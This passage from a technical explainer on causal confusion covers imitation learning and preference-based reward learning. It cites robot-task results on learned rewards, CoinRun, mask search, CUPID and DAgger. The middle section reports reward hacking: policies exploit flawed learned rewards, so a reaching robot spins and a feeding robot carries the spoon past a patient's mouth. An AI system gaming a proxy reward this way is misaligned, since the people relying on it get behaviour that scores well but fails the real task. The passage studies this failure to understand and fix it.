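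A model should ignore a change in wording only if the instruction still means the same thing. The clearest test therefore keeps the scene fixed and changes the requested task, for example by asking for the cup instead of the bowl. A model that still reaches for the bowl is choosing its action based on the scene rather than the instruction.

### Rewards learned from preferences

A learned reward can depend on the same kind of correlate as a cloned policy. In preference learning, people compare pairs of behaviours, and a network learns a reward that agrees with their choices. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. For each task, a program used the true reward to make 52,326 comparisons, so the comparisons contained no human mistakes. The researchers then trained policies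 on the learned reward and on the true one, with three runs each.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation did not cause the failure. In the reaching task, their average learned rewards were 45.0 and 3.4 respectively, but their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. This is reward hacking caused by a faulty learned reward. It also resembles model exploitation, because optimisation led the agent to states where the learned reward was wrong.

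The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, high speed correlated slightly with high reward, and spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the data. As Tien and colleagues gradually removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, performance improved almost in proportion. This is strong evidence that those inputs contributed to the failure, although removing them also made the reward slightly easier to learn.

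Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward therefore kept increasing as the spoon moved back, and the robot carried it past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head. The spoon's position was a cause of the true reward, but the network had learned the wrong relationship between them. A search over masks could not fix this, because it can only keep or remove an input.

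*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such failures "reward confusion" and compares them with a known result from the game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, and agents learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. These agents had the correct reward throughout training, so learning the right reward does not rule out this kind of mistake.

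### Using a remedy on a different problem

Guo and colleagues write that nobody has shown that any specialised remedy for causal confusion transfers from one instance of the problem to another. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tried de Haan and colleagues' mask search on their copycat tasks, allowing it 100 interactions with the environment. Its average reward was below plain cloning's on all four tasks where it could run, although some of the differences were small. On Hopper, it averaged 145 and plain cloning averaged 293. The other two tasks had too many inputs for the search.

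Wen and colleagues' remedy had not yet significantly improved performance on tasks with camera images. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. A policy can still repeat its last action even if it was trained with data showing that an expert looked at the traffic light.

CUPID depends less on the type of cue, because it traces failures to demonstrations without identifying the misleading cue. In another of Agia and colleagues' tasks, a real robot had to tuck a box under a shelf. The training data had 80 demonstrations of sliding the box and 40 of picking it up. The team then redistributed the weight inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time, while policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. But the method requires observed failures under the new conditions,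 and the data must already include a behaviour that works.

DAgger, which relies on expert queries, is the most general remedy but also one of the most resource-intensive. On Walker2d, it scored 2,170 with 1,000 queries, compared with 1,296 for Wen and colleagues' remedy and 2,428 for the expert. On Humanoid, it scored only 812 even with 500,000 queries, compared with 4,963 for the expert.
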